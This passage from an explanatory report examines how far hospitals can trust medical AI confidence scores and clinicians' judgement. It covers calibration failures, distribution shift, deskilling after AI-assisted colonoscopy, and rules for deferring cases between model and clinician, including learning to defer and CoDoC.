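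A model can repeat the same mistake, so agreement across its answers is weaker evidence of correctness than it seems. Byun and colleagues asked each question 20 times and found that agreement among the answers was better calibrated than the model's stated confidence. But Qwen3-VL-32B's confidence, measured this way, still averaged 95% while its accuracy was 65%. A version of the same model about one-sixteenth the size had a similar 30-point gap, so the larger size did not fix the overconfidence.

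### How many cases the model can keep

Stated confidence was a poor guide to which answers to trust on brain scans. In *Answer or Defer?*, Sabbaghziarani, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026) asked eight vision-language models whether single MRI slices showed a tumour or other gross abnormality, and how confident they were. The slices came from 150 patients treated for glioma, a type of brain tumour, and 100 healthy volunteers. For the glioma patients, the researchers chose the confidence threshold that kept the most slices within a given error rate. They did this after seeing the results, which favours the models. Even so, no threshold kept any slices within a 5% error rate for any model. At 10%, the best threshold kept 24.4% of slices for Gemma-4-12B and at most 2.5% for every other model.

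Gemma-4-12B's average confidence was 0.969 when it correctly reported an abnormality and 0.970 when it wrongly reported one. When it reported none, its average confidence was 0.905 whether it was right or wrong. The score therefore mostly reflects whether the model answered yes or no, which the clinician can already see. Stated confidence also doesn't show when a lesion is small, though small lesions are the easiest to miss. Qwen3.6-27B found the largest lesions nearly twice as often as the smallest, but its average confidence rose only from 0.95 to 0.96.

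Some of the models' answers may have been wrongly counted as errors. Annotators drew the reference outlines using several types of scan, and an outlined abnormality may be invisible on the one slice a model saw. But when the researchers kept only large lesions and clearly separate normal slices, the result at 5% was the same for all four models they rechecked.

Models trained to choose among listed options can do better. *MedJev* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that gives each option a probability instead of writing an answer. It was right on 62.33% of 36,286 test questions, and on 92.67% of the 14.4% where it was most confident, so the score does identify a much safer group. But a hospital using that threshold would have to set aside the model's answer in six of every seven cases, and about one in fourteen of the answers it kept would still be wrong. About 92% of the questions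 concerned figures from biomedical papers, so the share of cases above the threshold could be quite different in a clinic.

In *OmniMed-Jev*, Tang and Chen (2026) trained the same base model on the same images in two ways, once to write its answer and once to give a probability for each option. The two versions were about equally accurate, but the one that gave probabilities had a lower expected calibration error, at 0.08 rather than 0.26 for classifying images and 0.01 rather than 0.30 for findings on chest X-rays. The comparison somewhat favours that version, because it received more training signal per image and because Tang and Chen had to reconstruct probabilities for the version that wrote its answer.

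The most encouraging result comes from Decision2Care, an agent that gathers evidence by ordering examinations, blood tests and scans from a patient's record, then gives a diagnosis and the probability that it is right. Bao and colleagues tested it on 546 emergency admissions covering 12 diseases. Its confidence was high enough to keep 269 diagnoses (49.3%), of which 265 (98.5%) were right. Its confidence after one work-up ranked right diagnoses above wrong ones about as well as agreement across five work-ups by a competing agent did. For all the admissions, the single work-up cost $1.31 and the five work-ups cost between $103 and $399, depending on the language model.

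Almost half of the admissions the agent kept (130 of 269) were for appendicitis, and it diagnosed all 130 correctly. Without them, it was right on 135 of 139, or 97%, so the ease of diagnosing appendicitis explains only a little of the result. The scores also held up fairly well when the researchers replaced the decisive test results with normal ones. Overall accuracy fell to 22.2%, but the agent kept only 4.2% of cases, so its low confidence protected most of the patients. It was right on 84.3% of the cases it kept, down from 98.5% with the original test results.

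### Conditions the average hides

A model can be well calibrated over all patients and still be unreliable for particular diseases. *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner, 2026) examines models that predict 25 conditions in intensive-care patients. MedFuse, which combines patient records with chest X-rays, separated patients with and without each condition better than models that used only one of these sources. Its average AUROC for this task was 0.739.

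The researchers then tried selective prediction, in which the model withholds outputs flagged as unreliable. This did not improve the remaining predictions as expected, and their AUROC averaged over a range of thresholds was 0.705. Results tended to be worse for conditions with poorer calibration among the patients who had them. The expected calibration error was about 2% over all patients, but among patients who had the condition it was 25% for acute kidney failure and 92% for a group of upper respiratory diseases.

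Those last two figures probably overstate the miscalibration, because the formula includes only patients who have the condition. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 20% chance of having a disease, and 20 of them have it. The score is perfectly calibrated, but among the 20 patients with the disease it looks 80 percentage points too low. Scores for any rare condition will tend to look poorly calibrated on this measure.

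Selective prediction poses a danger to patients with rare conditions. The models' uncertainty was highest for probabilities near 50%, so a patient with a rare disease whom the model scores at 5% counts as a confident "no" and is not referred to a clinician. Setting aside the uncertain cases can also leave too few patients with the disease for a stable AUROC.

Temperature scaling left the selective AUROC at 0.705. Giving rare conditions more weight during training raised it to 0.764, although the gains for individual conditions were rarely statistically significant. The reweighting also raised the overall ECE from about 2% to 5%, so a hospital that chose between the two versions by overall calibration would have picked the one with the lower selective AUROC.

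### Different patients and different scanners

All these scores can fail under distribution shift, when the patients or equipment a model was tuned on differ from those it is now used with. The simplest case is a change in prevalence. Suppose a model is calibrated in a clinic where 10% of patients have the disease, and it gives one patient a score of 50%.

1. Before the scan, the odds of disease were 1 to 9. A score of 50% means odds of 1 to 1, so the findings multiplied the odds by 9. This multiplier is the likelihood ratio, which says how many times more probable a finding is in diseased than in healthy patients.
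2. In a screening programme where 1% of people have the disease, the odds before the scan are 1 to 99.
3. The same findings multiply them by 9, which gives 9 to 99, or 1 to 11. The probability of disease is 1/12, about 8%.

The model would still give a score of 50%. By the same arithmetic, a score of 90% in the clinic should become 45% in the screening programme. A hospital that knows both prevalences can correct every score this way if the disease looks the same in both places, but it often looks different because screening finds smaller and earlier tumours. A new scanner can also change the likelihood ratio, and then the hospital needs new cases with known diagnoses.

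A change in prevalence can make a model more confident, on average, in its wrong answers than in its right ones. Gemma-4-12B was more confident when it reported an abnormality than when it did not. Among the glioma patients, 70% of the slices were abnormal and 17% of its "yes" answers were wrong. Sabbaghziarani and colleagues calculated that if 10% of the slices had been abnormal, 81% of those answers would have been wrong, with the same sensitivity and specificity. Among the healthy volunteers every "yes" was wrong, so the wrong answers had higher average confidence than the right ones. A hospital that accepted the most confident answers would therefore tend to select correct answers for the glioma patients but errors for the healthy volunteers.

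Testing on the wrong population can also make a poor model look safe. InternVL2.5-8B correctly identified 96% of the slices from healthy volunteers as normal but missed more than half of the abnormal slices from glioma patients.

Larger shifts affect accuracy as well. Zhang and colleagues ran OmniMed-Jev on their own benchmarks, where it was right on 95% of children's chest X-rays but on only 33% of four-option questions about figures from biomedical papers, where guessing would get 25%. Tang and Chen had measured the model's calibration only on held-out data from the same sources as its training data. Confidence that matched its accuracy on the X-rays would be far too high for the figure questions.

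### When the clinician is no better

Even a perfectly calibrated score gives only the model's chance of being right, not the clinician's. Decision2Care left 277 of the 546 admissions for a clinician to review, and its own diagnosis was right in 210 of them (76%). Passing these cases to clinicians improves accuracy only if they are right in more than 76% of them.

Bao and colleagues cite an earlier study in which four board-certified physicians correctly diagnosed 77.6% of 290 admissions from the benchmark that supplied most of these cases. That sample included both easy and hard cases. If physicians did equally well on the 277 uncertain admissions, reviewing them all would give the hospital about five more correct diagnoses. If physicians, like the agent, found those cases harder than average, the reviews could lower accuracy. There is some reason to expect this, since the clinicians often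 made the same errors as the agent when predicting mortality.

Even when a model is confident, a clinician may be more accurate. If the model is right 90% of the time at a given score, but a clinician who can examine those patients is right 97% of the time, the clinician is the better choice for them. Two patients can also both get a score of 60% when only one of them would benefit from a dermatologist's opinion on the same image. One patient's image may be too blurred for anyone to read, while the other's shows a rash that was rare in the model's training data but that a dermatologist would recognise at once.

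## What a clinician's confidence and knowledge are worth

A hospital that passes uncertain cases to a clinician needs to know how likely the clinician is to be right about them. It could ask clinicians to rate their confidence, then test those ratings for calibration and ranking, as it would test a model's scores.

### Confident people and confident answers

In *Exploring confidence in recognizing oral cancer among dentists and dental students*, participants diagnosed seven cases and rated their confidence from 1 to 10. On the easiest case, 70% were right and average confidence was 7.2. On the hardest, only 35% were right, but average confidence was still 6.3. The ratings are not probabilities, so they have no expected calibration error, but they gave little warning that participants were much more likely to be wrong on the hardest case.

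Average confidence ranked the cases fairly well. The two cases with the highest average confidence had the highest accuracy, and the two with the lowest had the lowest. But a hospital usually has one clinician's rating, not an average over many. Ratings of the same case had a standard deviation of about 2.7 points, three times the gap between the easiest and hardest cases. Much of that spread came from differences between people, since participants who rated one case high tended to rate the others high.

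Internal medicine residents showed a similar pattern in *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy*. Residents who were more confident on average were hardly more accurate, with differences in average confidence explaining only 3% of the variation in average accuracy. However, they said the cases they got right were less complex and took less effort than the ones they got wrong, so they had some sense of which of their own diagnoses were likely to be wrong. This fits with earlier research cited in *Frequency and predictors of unspecific medical diagnoses in the emergency department*, which linked physicians' confidence in a case to their accuracy.

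In an invented example, Dr A gives a confidence of 9 when right and 7 when wrong, while Dr B gives 6 and 4. Each doctor's ratings separate their own right and wrong answers perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. If they see equally many patients and are equally accurate, pooling their ratings lowers the AUROC to 0.75, because Dr A's wrong answers rank above Dr B's right ones. A rule that sends every rating below 6.5 for a second opinion would review all of Dr B's cases and none of Dr A's. Separate thresholds of, for example, 8 for Dr A and 5 for Dr B would flag every mistake, but to set them the hospital needs a record of each doctor's past ratings and the true diagnoses.

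Doubt doesn't always lead clinicians to seek help. The residents wanted to consult another resource in 68% of the cases they got wrong and 59% of those they got right, a difference that could be due to chance. If a hospital had relied on them to ask for help, they would not have asked in about a third of the cases they got wrong.

### Experience is a weak guide to accuracy

Training can raise confidence more than accuracy. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 21 clinicians to read children's records and decide whether to refer each child for an autism evaluation. Working without software, the 11 who had completed their medical training averaged 1.45 on a confidence scale from 0 to 2, while the 10 trainees averaged 0.70. But the trained clinicians were right in 15 of 22 decisions (68%) and the trainees in 13 of 20 (65%). The sample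 is too small to rule out a real difference in accuracy, but the difference in confidence is much clearer.

Colonoscopy has more data, because clinics routinely record what each endoscopist finds. The usual measure is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into bowel cancer. This rate doesn't measure sensitivity, because nobody knows how many adenomas the endoscopist missed, and it depends partly on who the patients are. At one centre described in *Artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy improves adenoma detection rates in routine colonoscopy practice*, four experienced endoscopists had rates of 19.0%, 21.4%, 40.7% and 45.7%. Five trainees had a combined rate of 34.2%, with AI assistance in some of their colonoscopies.

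*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports equally large differences in Norway. Before any of them used AI, six experienced endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of colonoscopies, and seven less experienced colleagues did so in 31.9%. Within the experienced group, individual rates ranged from 11.6% to 37.3%. Some of these differences must come from the patients, and the less experienced endoscopists may have overestimated the size of polyps, which they judged by eye. Still, rates varied much more between individuals than between the two groups, so a hospital would learn little about an endoscopist's detection rate from seniority alone.

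Measuring an individual clinician's performance takes many cases. If an endoscopist finds a polyp in 30 of 100 colonoscopies, the 95% margin of error is about 9 percentage points. An individual's accuracy also varies over time. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) notes that vigilance declines with fatigue, interruptions and heavy caseloads, whereas a model gives the same output for the same input at any hour. A clinician's average accuracy therefore hides differences between good and bad hours, as well as between easy and hard cases.

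### What the clinician knows and the model does not

Clinicians may also have private information, relevant facts that the model never receives. They may have examined the patient, heard the history first-hand, or know that the patient lives alone and would struggle to come back if the symptoms got worse. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) presents a test for whether clinicians make good use of such information.

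Comparing a physician's accuracy with an algorithm's can't show whether the physician adds information. Suppose an outcome depends on X, which is in the record, and U, which only the physician can observe. An algorithm uses the exact value of X, while the physician uses both X and U but notices only whether each is high or low. The algorithm may be much more accurate, yet the physician's judgement contains information about U that no algorithm restricted to X can recover. Another physician who ignores U could be just as inaccurate as the first and add nothing to the algorithm.

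Alur and colleagues applied their test to 3,617 patients who came to the emergency departments of three US hospitals with gastrointestinal bleeding. Physicians had to decide whether to admit each patient. The Glasgow-Blatchford score, a standard risk score from 0 to 23, uses nine characteristics, including blood pressure, haemoglobin and whether the patient has fainted. It doesn't include whether the patient takes blood thinners, which can make bleeding worse, but a physician can ask about them.

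The researchers counted an admission as correct if the patient needed an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and had to be readmitted within 30 days. About 42% of patients had one of these outcomes.

| Who is admitted | Share admitted | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians' choice | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Score above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
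| Score above 2 | 73% | 66% | 97% | 43% |
| Score above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

Admitting only patients with a score above 2 would have avoided about 400 unnecessary admissions but sent home about 30 more patients who later had an adverse outcome. Given these figures, a hospital might well prefer the score to the physicians. The test instead checks whether the physicians' decisions still predict the outcome among patients the score does not distinguish.

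1. Pair up patients who are identical on all nine characteristics.
2. Count the physicians' errors, meaning patients they admitted who had no adverse outcome and patients they sent home who had one.
3. For each pair, toss a coin. If it lands heads, swap the two admission decisions but leave the outcomes as they are. Then count the errors again.
4. Repeat step 3 many times. Alur and colleagues did so 1,000 times.
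5. Calculate how often the shuffled decisions do as well as the real ones. If they rarely do, the physicians were probably using something beyond the nine characteristics.

If the physicians knew nothing beyond the score's inputs, chance would determine which of two patients with the same recorded characteristics they admitted, and swapping the two decisions would make no difference on average. This null hypothesis, Y ⊥ Ŷ | X, means that once the recorded characteristics X are known, the physician's decision Ŷ gives no further information about the outcome Y.

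A swap changes the number of errors only if the physicians admitted just one of the two patients and just one had an adverse outcome. This was true of 44 of the 1,000 identical pairs. In 42 of those, the physicians had admitted the patient with the adverse outcome, compared with about 22 expected by chance. Alur and colleagues conclude that the physicians were using information that no algorithm could extract from those nine characteristics.

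The physicians' private information gave them a small advantage. Choosing the right patient in 42 pairs instead of 22 avoids two errors in each of the 20 additional pairs, or 40 errors among 2,000 patients, which is 2 percentage points of accuracy. The rule of admitting patients with a score above 2 was 11 points more accurate than the physicians. They lost far more accuracy by admitting so many patients than they gained from their private information, though they may have done so deliberately to avoid missing a dangerous bleed.

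Admission itself could also explain part of the advantage. A patient in hospital can have an urgent procedure for a bleed that might have stopped by itself at home. Alur and colleagues reduce this problem by counting readmissions, and they point out that a specialist, not the emergency physician, usually decides on the procedure. But the physician's decision may still affect the outcome, and their method assumes that it doesn't.

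A negative result would mean that the test found no sign of useful private information, though there could still be some. With 100 pairs from the same data, six pairs could change the number of errors, and the physicians were right in five of them. The p-value was 0.061, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. With 250 pairs, it was 0.003. A small hospital could easily get a negative result even if its physicians were as good as these.

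A negative result would not by itself justify letting the model decide alone. The clinicians might know things that matter for another outcome, such as whether the patient can cope at home. A few might add useful information that the test misses because it pools everyone's decisions. Clinicians may also collect some of the model's inputs, for example by asking whether the patient has fainted.

The result also depends on the model's inputs. A model that uses the full record, including the medication list, may already capture much of what the emergency physicians knew. A hospital could test this by pairing patients who received the same score from its own model, which is more practical than matching on every input because hardly any two patients have identical full records.

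### When software raises confidence but not accuracy

Clinicians' accuracy and confidence can change once they start using a model, so measurements taken beforehand may no longer apply. In the study by Leroy and colleagues, each clinician judged two of their four cases with ADIS, software that underlines behaviours relevant to autism in a child's record and suggests a diagnosis.

| | Right without ADIS | Right with ADIS | Confidence without ADIS | Confidence with ADIS |
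|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trainees | 13 of 20 | 11 of 20 | 0.70 | 1.15 |
| Trained clinicians | 15 of 22 | 13 of 22 | 1.45 | 1.50 |
| All | 28 of 42 | 24 of 42 | 1.09 | 1.33 |

Nearly all the added confidence came from the trainees, who were no more accurate with the software than without it. Someone who had learned to be cautious when a trainee hesitated would lose that signal.

The evidence is thin, however. The drop in accuracy amounts to four decisions and could easily be chance. The overall rise in confidence has a p-value of 0.058, just above the conventional threshold of 0.05, although Leroy and colleagues call it significant in their discussion. They also deliberately included cases in which ADIS was wrong, which accounted for 10 of the 42 assisted decisions. Trainees made four of those 10 decisions and got all four wrong. With fewer wrong suggestions, accuracy might have risen. The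 grading is also debatable, because the clinicians decided whether to refer a child for evaluation, while the reference standard was an expert's diagnosis. Referring a child who turns out not to have autism may be reasonable.

### Whether clinicians lose skill

Over the longer term, clinicians who rely on a model may become worse at working without it. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* distinguishes three forms of this problem. Deskilling is losing an ability that a clinician already has. Never-skilling is failing to develop an ability because AI does the work through which a trainee would have learned it. Mis-skilling is learning the wrong thing from a model's errors.

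The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced software that marks possible polyps on the screen during a colonoscopy. The date determined whether the software was on. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

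Their adenoma detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for factors including patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower. The rate of advanced adenomas, which are more likely to become cancer, was almost the same (0.062 per colonoscopy before and 0.063 after), and the endoscopists found six cancers before and eight after.

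The study compared two periods without randomisation, so any other change between them could have caused the drop. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, counting those done with AI. Busier endoscopists may have been more tired or spent less time on each patient. The count omits the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the software arrived, so the real increase was probably larger. Osmani also doubted that clinicians with an average of 27 years' experience would lose a skill in three months, and suggested they may have changed their habits instead.

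The gastroenterologist Zhou (2025) notes in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* that the study did not report withdrawal time, the time the endoscopist spends inspecting the bowel while pulling the instrument out. Shorter inspections could account for a lower detection rate, whether endoscopists hurried because of their workload or because they expected the software to catch abnormalities.

Another reason for caution is that the detection rate was lower even with the software switched on. It was 25.3%, compared with 28.4% before the software arrived, according to The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists*. Either the software could not make up for the lost skill, or something unrelated to skill, such as workload or a different mix of patients, lowered detection on all days.

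These figures also show how deskilling could distort trials of AI. The software seems to add 2.9 percentage points compared with AI-free days in the same months, but to subtract 3.1 compared with the period before its introduction. If using AI makes endoscopists worse at working without it, a trial in which the same people work in both arms will exaggerate the benefit. Zhou finds that claim of exaggeration hard to support without checking whether the endoscopists in each trial's control arm had used AI.

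Two other studies found no overall loss of skill. Pedersen and colleagues followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The experienced group found polyps of at least 5 mm in 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2% of colonoscopies, and the less experienced group in 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%. The 36.3% does not show that the less experienced group learned from the software, because three of its seven members, all with below-average detection rates at the start, did only 14 to 25 colonoscopies in the final phase. When the analysis accounted for which endoscopist did each colonoscopy, the group's odds of finding a polyp in the final phase were almost the same as at the start.

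The Norwegian result contradicts the Polish one less directly than it seems to. The confidence interval for the experienced group still allows a drop from 28% to about 23%. Budzyń and colleagues also measured performance without AI while the endoscopists were still using it on other days, whereas Pedersen and colleagues measured performance after the endoscopists had stopped using AI. Endoscopists who get used to on-screen markers might look less carefully on days without them, then recover once they stop using the software altogether.

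The Japanese study *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) is closer to the Polish one in this respect, since only half of the centre's examination rooms had AI. Over three years and 4,712 colonoscopies, detection without AI did not decline. Endoscopists who started with a detection rate of at least 25% improved, and the others stayed about the same. But three years is long enough for people to improve through practice, which could hide a loss caused by the software. An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, adds that the study covered a single centre and that the team included developers of the software. It also describes the Polish decline as greatest among less experienced endoscopists, although everyone in that study was experienced.

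The studies do not establish whether AI caused the Polish decline. In their reply to letters about the study, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori describe it as hypothesis-generating and call for rigorous trials. In one of those letters, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that endoscopists may be reallocating their skills, spending less effort on spotting polyps and more on exposing the whole bowel wall or deciding which growths matter. The Polish study did not measure how endoscopists used their attention, so this is also a hypothesis. Their practical advice, which holds either way, is that hospitals should track performance with and without AI separately and schedule regular work with the software switched off. A hospital that measures only assisted performance would not know how well its clinicians manage when the software fails, or how far to trust their judgement when they disagree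 with it.

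## Rules that assign each case to the model or the clinician

A hospital that has measured how often its model and its clinicians are right can use those figures to write a deferral rule, which determines whether to follow the model or the clinician in each new case.

### The cheaper judge for each case

Suppose the rule uses some information about the case, x, such as the model's score. It needs three figures:

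- M(x), the average cost of the model's mistakes on cases with that x.
- C(x), the average cost of the clinician's mistakes on the same cases.
- t, the cost of the clinician's time for one case.

Leaving a case with the model costs M(x) on average, and deferring it costs C(x) + t. If clinicians have time for every deferred case, the choice for one patient doesn't affect the cost for any other, so the hospital gets the lowest total cost by taking the cheaper option each time. It should defer when

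C(x) + t < M(x)

If all mistakes are equally serious and the clinician's time is not a concern, the rule is to defer to the clinician when the clinician is more likely than the model to be right. Mozannar and Sontag (2020) prove in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* that this rule gives the fewest mistakes possible with the information in the model's input, x.

An older rule, which Chow published in 1970, uses only the model's confidence. It assumes that every withheld answer carries the same penalty, c, so the model should answer only when its confidence is at least 1 − c. If c is 0.20, the model answers when it is at least 80% confident. The table compares the two rules on three invented groups of 100 patients, assuming that the model is calibrated and that using clinician time carries no penalty.

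| Group | Model right | Clinician right | Chow's rule | Optimal rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 90 | Defer | Defer |
| B | 60 | 50 | Defer | Keep |
| C | 90 | 97 | Keep | Defer |
| Total right | 210 | 237 | 230 | 247 |

Chow's rule does worse here than sending everyone to the clinician. It defers group B because those patients are hard for the model, but they are even harder for the clinician. It leaves group C to the model, which does well on those patients, although the clinician does better. If we also counted the clinician's time, group C might go back to the model. Deferring group C prevents 7 mistakes, which isn't worthwhile if 100 readings are as bad as 10 mistakes.

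*Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) shows that Chow's approach is the special case in which the clinician does equally well on every patient. In the paper's melanoma example, a model may be poor at detecting melanomas that lack pigment, but if the doctor is even worse, the model should answer despite its uncertainty.

### When a missed cancer costs more than a false recall

In screening, some mistakes are much more harmful than others. Suppose a model gives low scores to 1,000 mammograms, including 20 from women with cancer, and clears them all. A radiologist reading them would find 12 of the cancers and recall 50 healthy women for further tests. The model is right in 980 cases and the radiologist in 942, so the simple form of the rule would assign every case to the model.

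Now let a missed cancer cost as much as k false recalls, and let one reading cost r false recalls. The model's mistakes cost 20k. The radiologist misses 8 cancers, so deferral costs 8k + 50 + 1,000r. Deferral therefore pays when

12k > 50 + 1,000r

k must be above 4.2 if readings are free (r = 0), and above 8.3 if 20 readings cost as much as one false recall (r = 0.05).

The hospital can do better by dividing the 1,000 cases by score. Suppose most of the cancers are among the 200 highest scores.

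| Cases | Cancers | Found by radiologist | False recalls | Deferral pays when (r = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 highest scores | 15 | 10 | 15 | k > 2.5 |
| 800 lowest scores | 5 | 2 | 35 | k > 37.5 |

If k is 10, leaving everything with the model results in a loss equivalent to 200 false recalls. Deferring everything reduces the loss to 180, and deferring only the 200 highest scores reduces it to 125. A rule that treats all low scores alike would miss most of this reduction.

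### Learning the rule from past decisions

Nobody knows C(x) in advance, so a hospital has to estimate it from clinicians' past decisions. Madras and colleagues introduced learning to defer, in which a model learns to diagnose and to defer at the same time. Training minimises the model's loss on the cases it keeps plus the clinician's loss on the cases it defers. The method treats the clinician as a fixed decision-maker who may have information that the model lacks. They tested it on partly synthetic data because real decision data were hard to obtain.

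A simpler method is to train one model to diagnose and another to predict whether the clinician will be right, then compare their confidence. With enough data and flexible enough models, this also gives the optimal rule. Mozannar and Sontag show how it can fail with a less flexible model. In their example, an expert diagnoses the larger of two patient groups perfectly, and no simple model can fit both groups. A model trained on everyone fits neither group well. Training that takes the expert into account can fit the model to the smaller group and leave the larger one to the expert.

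Their own method adds one more class, "defer", to the list of possible diagnoses. The model gives a probability to each diagnosis and to "defer", and these add up to 1. For a past patient with a known diagnosis, the training loss is

loss = −log p(true diagnosis) − R × log p(defer)

where R is 1 if the clinician was right about that patient and 0 if not. When the clinician was wrong, only a higher probability for the true diagnosis reduces the loss. When the clinician was right, a higher probability for "defer" reduces it as well, so the two compete.

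Suppose that among patients with the same x, 70% have cancer and 30% have a benign lesion, and the clinician is right about 80% of them. The loss is lowest when the three probabilities are in the ratio 70:30:80, which gives 0.39 for cancer, 0.17 for benign and 0.44 for "defer". "Defer" has the highest probability, so the clinician decides the case. If the clinician were right about only 60%, the ratio would be 70:30:60, and the model would classify the case as cancer. Choosing the highest probability therefore reproduces the simple form of the optimal rule.

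A hospital can also give less weight to the first term for patients the clinician diagnosed correctly, so that the model learns more from the patients the clinician misdiagnosed. Mozannar and Sontag tested the method on chest X-rays and other data, but they used synthetic experts for the X-rays.

### CoDoC

Hospitals usually can't retrain a commercial diagnostic model because of regulation and intellectual property restrictions. CoDoC (Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow) leaves the model unchanged and learns only a rule for when to defer to clinicians. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) describes the system, and *Nature Medicine* published the work in 2023. Google funded the work and employed most of the team.

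CoDoC needs the model's score, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis for each past patient, but no images.

1. Sort the past patients into four groups: diseased patients whom the clinician flagged, diseased patients whom the clinician cleared, and the same two groups for healthy patients.
2. For each group, estimate a smooth curve, or density, that shows how common each score is.
3. Choose λ, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much sensitivity counts relative to specificity.
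4. Use the four curves to calculate the advantage of deferring at each score.
5. Defer wherever the advantage is above zero.

Below the operating point, the model clears every patient, so deferral changes the outcome only for patients whom the clinician would flag. It gains sensitivity if they are diseased and loses specificity if they are healthy:

advantage = λ × (share of diseased patients with this score whom the clinician flags) − (1 − λ) × (share of healthy patients with this score whom the clinician flags)

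The denominator for each share is all diseased or all healthy patients, regardless of score. Above the operating point, the model flags every patient, so deferring to the clinician changes the result only for patients the clinician would clear. Deferral raises specificity when those patients are healthy and lowers sensitivity when they are diseased.

The range of scores deferred to the clinician begins and ends where the advantage crosses zero. *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare* (Dvijotham and Cemgil, 2023) describes the typical case, in which the model handles very low and very high scores and the clinician handles those in between.

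Choosing λ requires the same value judgement as choosing k. Suppose the 1,000 low-scored mammograms come from a programme with 100 cancers among 10,000 women. Deferring them raises sensitivity by 12 percentage points (12 of 100 cancers) and lowers specificity by about 0.5 points (50 of 9,900 healthy women). Setting λ to 0.5 gives a point of sensitivity the same weight as a point of specificity. Since a point of sensitivity is one cancer and a point of specificity is 99 healthy women, this setting treats one missed cancer as being as bad as 99 false recalls. A hospital that considers a missed cancer as bad as 10 false recalls would set λ to about 0.09.

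Step 2 matters most when there are few cancers. An earlier approach, threshold search, tries different cut-offs and keeps those that perform best on past cases. With little data, many cut-offs do equally well, and there is no way to tell which will work on new patients. The smooth curves cross at definite points. Dvijotham and colleagues found almost no difference between the two approaches on large datasets, but CoDoC did better with fewer than 1,000 past cases.

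### How much CoDoC gained

The table shows sensitivity and specificity, in per cent, when the team set CoDoC to improve specificity. In double reading, the usual practice in UK breast screening, two readers judge each mammogram and arbitration may bring in a third opinion.

| Task | CoDoC | Clinicians alone | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK mammograms, deferring to one reader | 64.4 / 96.5 | 62.7 / 92.8 | 64.9 / 93.9 |
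| UK mammograms, deferring to double reading | 68.3 / 96.9 | 67.6 / 96.1 | 64.9 / 93.9 |
| US mammograms, deferring to one reader | 96.7 / 90.9 | 96.7 / 84.5 | 86.7 / 70.0 |
| Tuberculosis X-rays, manufacturer 3 | 89.2 / 67.7 | 89.4 / 62.4 | 89.7 / 62.7 |
| Tuberculosis X-rays, manufacturer 5 | 91.8 / 71.7 | 89.4 / 62.4 | 92.8 / 69.1 |

The UK test covered 25,856 women, of whom 414 had a biopsy-confirmed cancer within 39 months. Deferring to double reading cut readings per woman from 2.1 to 0.7. Dvijotham and Cemgil report 25% fewer false positives than with double reading alone. The preprint's table implies a smaller drop of about a fifth, from 3.9% of healthy women to 3.1%.

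Deferring to one reader saved far more time, with only 0.15 readings per woman. Dvijotham and colleagues call this more accurate than double reading, but the table shows that sensitivity was 3.2 points lower, or about 13 more missed cancers, while specificity was 0.4 points higher, or about 100 fewer false recalls. Whether CoDoC is better depends almost entirely on the value of radiologists' time. If that time is ignored, CoDoC is better only if a missed cancer is less than about eight times as bad as a false recall. If 20 readings count as much as one false recall, the 50,000 readings saved raise that limit to about 200 times.

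The study's statistical test also allows for some loss of sensitivity. Sensitivity is "non-inferior" if the test rules out a drop of more than 5 percentage points, which in the UK data would mean about 20 more missed cancers.

The gain in specificity looks larger on the US mammograms, which came from New York University's hospitals. But that test set included only about 30 women with cancer, so missing one more cancer lowers the sensitivity by about 3 percentage points. Verification bias also favours the radiologists, because the reference standard counted only cancers that a biopsy confirmed within 120 days.

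This problem does not arise in the tuberculosis data, because all 23,954 people, at three screening centres in Dhaka, had both an X-ray and a laboratory test. The task was to decide from the X-ray who needed the laboratory test. CoDoC raised specificity by 2.7, 1.7 and 5.0 percentage points for the systems from manufacturers 1, 2 and 3, and a radiologist had to read roughly one X-ray in three or four. If CoDoC deferred people with and without tuberculosis equally often, radiologists read between 5 and 16 X-rays for each unnecessary test avoided, which may not be worthwhile where radiologists are scarcer than test kits.

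CoDoC did not beat the model alone for manufacturers 4 and 5. To test whether a better rule could have, the team fitted a rule with up to ten separate deferral ranges directly to the test cases, which overstates how well it would do on new cases. Even this rule barely improved on the model, so no rule based on the score alone could have helped much. A rule that also used other information, such as image quality, might still find cases on which the radiologist does better.

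A model's score can carry some of that information. In the UK test, CoDoC had no access to women's ages, but it deferred to the reader more often for women over 70, for whom the model had much lower specificity than the reader. These deferrals recovered much of the lost specificity, though CoDoC still did no better than the reader in that group.

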